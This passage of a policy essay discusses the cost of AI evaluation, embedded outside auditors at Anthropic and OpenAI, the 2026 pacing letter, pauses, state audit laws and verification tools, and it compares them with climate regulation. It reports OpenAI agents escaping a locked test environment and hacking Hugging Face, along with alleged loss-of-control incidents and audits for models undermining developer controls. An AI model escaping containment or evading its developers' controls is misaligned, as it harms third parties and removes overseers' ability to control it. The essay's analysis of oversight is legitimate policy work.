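Evaluation is further along, but longer tasks make it more expensive. Suppose testers want three people to attempt each of 50 tasks, so they can compare a model with humans. At one hour per task, that takes 150 hours. At 40 hours per task, it takes 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Steinhardt cites METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, they would go from one-hour to 40-hour tasks in about three years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026. Evaluation will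 therefore get cheaper only if new tools save labour faster than the tasks get longer.

Transluce sells such a tool, Docent, which helps people analyse what AI agents did. Steinhardt says its costs have fallen with use, as the experience curve predicts, but he gives no figures. Using AI to check AI can produce poor results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output often left out key details, was wrong or sounded too confident.

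Companies' concern about what outsiders will learn is a bigger obstacle to outside audits than money. Apollo Research's study will take 24 person-months. Even at an assumed $40,000 per person-month, that is $960,000, less than a third of the price of one rack of advanced AI hardware. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

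Steinhardt expects secure enclaves and similar tools to ease this conflict, and they might, since an auditor could analyze a model without taking a copy of it. They would help less with publishing the results, because if a secret training method is what makes a model dangerous, a useful report has to include some information about that method.

### The letter, the pauses and the pledges

In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control how fast the most capable AI advances across the industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

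The signatories did not agree on what the tools should be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

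Some AI models had already been restricted without such tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged it about as capable as the models that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The officials needed some evidence of what the models could do, so existing tests probably mattered. They did not need new tools to check compliance, because they could see whether a company was selling a model.

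OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company also paused its own training after the breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company can pause on its own without verification because it isn't relying on anyone else's promise. But the signatories worried that no company would slow down for long while its competitors kept going.

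In September, Amodei proposed a plan that begins with people instead of new technology. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give the same access.

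Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

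| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
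| Publication | No veto on findings about risk, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |

Both groups can publicly explain how redactions limit their work. Apollo Research's evaluators have less access to staff than the word "employee" suggests, because OpenAI approves in advance which employees they can speak to. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform the company before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter study, in which its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own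 tests for deception and similar behaviour.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right. OpenAI answered such criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, also without standards, so the difference probably reflects what each company was willing to allow.

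### Could legal duties create the tools?

People who believe in technology forcing would require audits now and expect the tools to follow. Some states have started to do this. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. Anthropic supported both laws, according to The Decoder. Lawmakers developed them before any company had given outsiders the kind of access employees have, so they did not wait for a mature auditing industry.

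A legal duty would also create customers for verification tools. The Institute for Progress says verification is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone, so its developers resemble the firm in the earlier example whose substitute sells only if a limit passes. But requiring new technology by law worked for the catalytic converter partly because the technology was nearly ready. Audits are similar, since trained people can already do them. Cryptographic proofs of a whole training run are closer to the electric cars California mandated in 1990, before the technology was ready.

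For verification, the institute recommends public support, mainly through a consortium of government and industry. The consortium would provide test hardware, offer prizes and coordinate construction of a data centre where outsiders could verify every computing job. Some prizes would go to teams that cheat on a mock agreement without getting caught. The institute also wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. This resembles the support-first approach to clean energy, but it seems less likely to build a lobby for limits, since an industry of 50 people has few voters or factories.

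### Is political will the real shortage?

In his own account of 2026, Amodei gives more weight to evidence of danger than to cheaper tools. In June, he wrote that transparency laws and export controls had "felt like all that was possible". He thought this had changed in the previous few months, above all because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage an AI model could do to computer security. Testing played a part in showing what the model could do, but Mythos would have alarmed governments even if the tests had been expensive.

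The lawmakers behind three state AI laws did not want to wait either, and in September they called on all the leading companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly (2026)). Energy policy offers some support for their position. An article in Resources that draws lessons for AI from the energy transition notes that well-designed policies such as carbon prices have gone unused at the federal level for years. A shortage of tools can't explain that, because economists knew how to tax carbon long before solar power was cheap.

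But public fear may not last long enough to produce a law. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, argues that disasters alone rarely changed climate policy and that AI safety lacks a broad movement to keep up the pressure. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27 percent about AI systems escaping control. If voters share these priorities, the best-developed safety tests measure a risk that most of them do not put first.

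### "The tools are not ready" as a reason to wait

A company that opposes a limit can call for better tools without offending anyone. California's 1963 exhaust law gave carmakers the same opening because its requirements depended on devices being certified first. When the letter appeared in July 2026, OpenAI said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the tools (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The statement did not commit OpenAI to do anything at a particular time. Anthropic also welcomed the call for tools (Gold, 2026, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), but it later opened its offices to METR.

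Whether the excuse is fair depends on who has to trust whom. The Institute for Progress thinks a government might be able to enforce limits on its own companies today, without new technology, because it can threaten them with legal action. Whistleblowers, company records and courts can do much of what a meter would do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of loss of control, including the Hugging Face breach (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models used only inside the company (Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

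Rival countries have no court that both accept. A treaty today would need intrusive inspections or the closure of data centres, and better meters could make agreement much easier. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology argues that verification technology would supply the trust these agreements need. But the technology would not remove the incentive to free-ride. In Barrett's treaty model, every country can see who has cut emissions, and most still stay out of the treaty. Immature tools are therefore a good reason to delay an international treaty but a poor reason to delay a national audit law.

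### No safe substitute

Solar power could replace coal because its electricity is just as useful, apart from when it is available. The most capable AI has no comparable substitute. A company barred from training a stronger model can sell a weaker one, but customers will notice the difference. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about 2023, concludes that safe AI is unlikely ever to beat unsafe AI economically, and suggests limits on nuclear weapons as a closer parallel. The EU required watermarks for text before anyone had invented a robust one, so the essay is too pessimistic in claiming that governments cannot do this.

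Safety research could narrow the gap. If a training method made models more honest without making them less capable, companies would have little reason to resist a rule requiring it. Catalytic converters are a partial precedent, because they left drivers with nearly the same car. Nobody has yet shown that such a method exists for the risks that worry the signatories most. Even with such a method, companies would still lose something under a limit on pace.

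A limit would also delay real benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would lose a million lives unless the extra time reduced the chance of a disaster. A $10 million verification system would not reduce that loss. In climate policy, the loss from closing a coal plant shrank to the extra cost of clean electricity, which eventually disappeared in many places. Amodei still supports pacing because he thinks a year or two of extra safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

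The Institute for Progress proposes limiting only the most dangerous automated research and encouraging companies to move their staff and computers to medicine, other applications or safety work, so that fewer benefits are lost. This plan is the strongest case for Steinhardt's programme because it depends on meters that can distinguish between kinds of work. Better defences against cyberattacks could also help. The institute argues that the government would not have needed to restrict the Mythos models if critical systems had been more secure.

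AI is easier to regulate than climate change in one respect, because only a few companies and perhaps a dozen countries matter, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. This may not last. The institute estimates that Chinese and openly released models trail the best American ones by around eight months, so a limit on American companies alone might not hold back dangerous capabilities for long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, are more optimistic and would start with national rules. They argue that Chinese companies learn partly by copying or stealing from American models, so slower American progress would slow China too.
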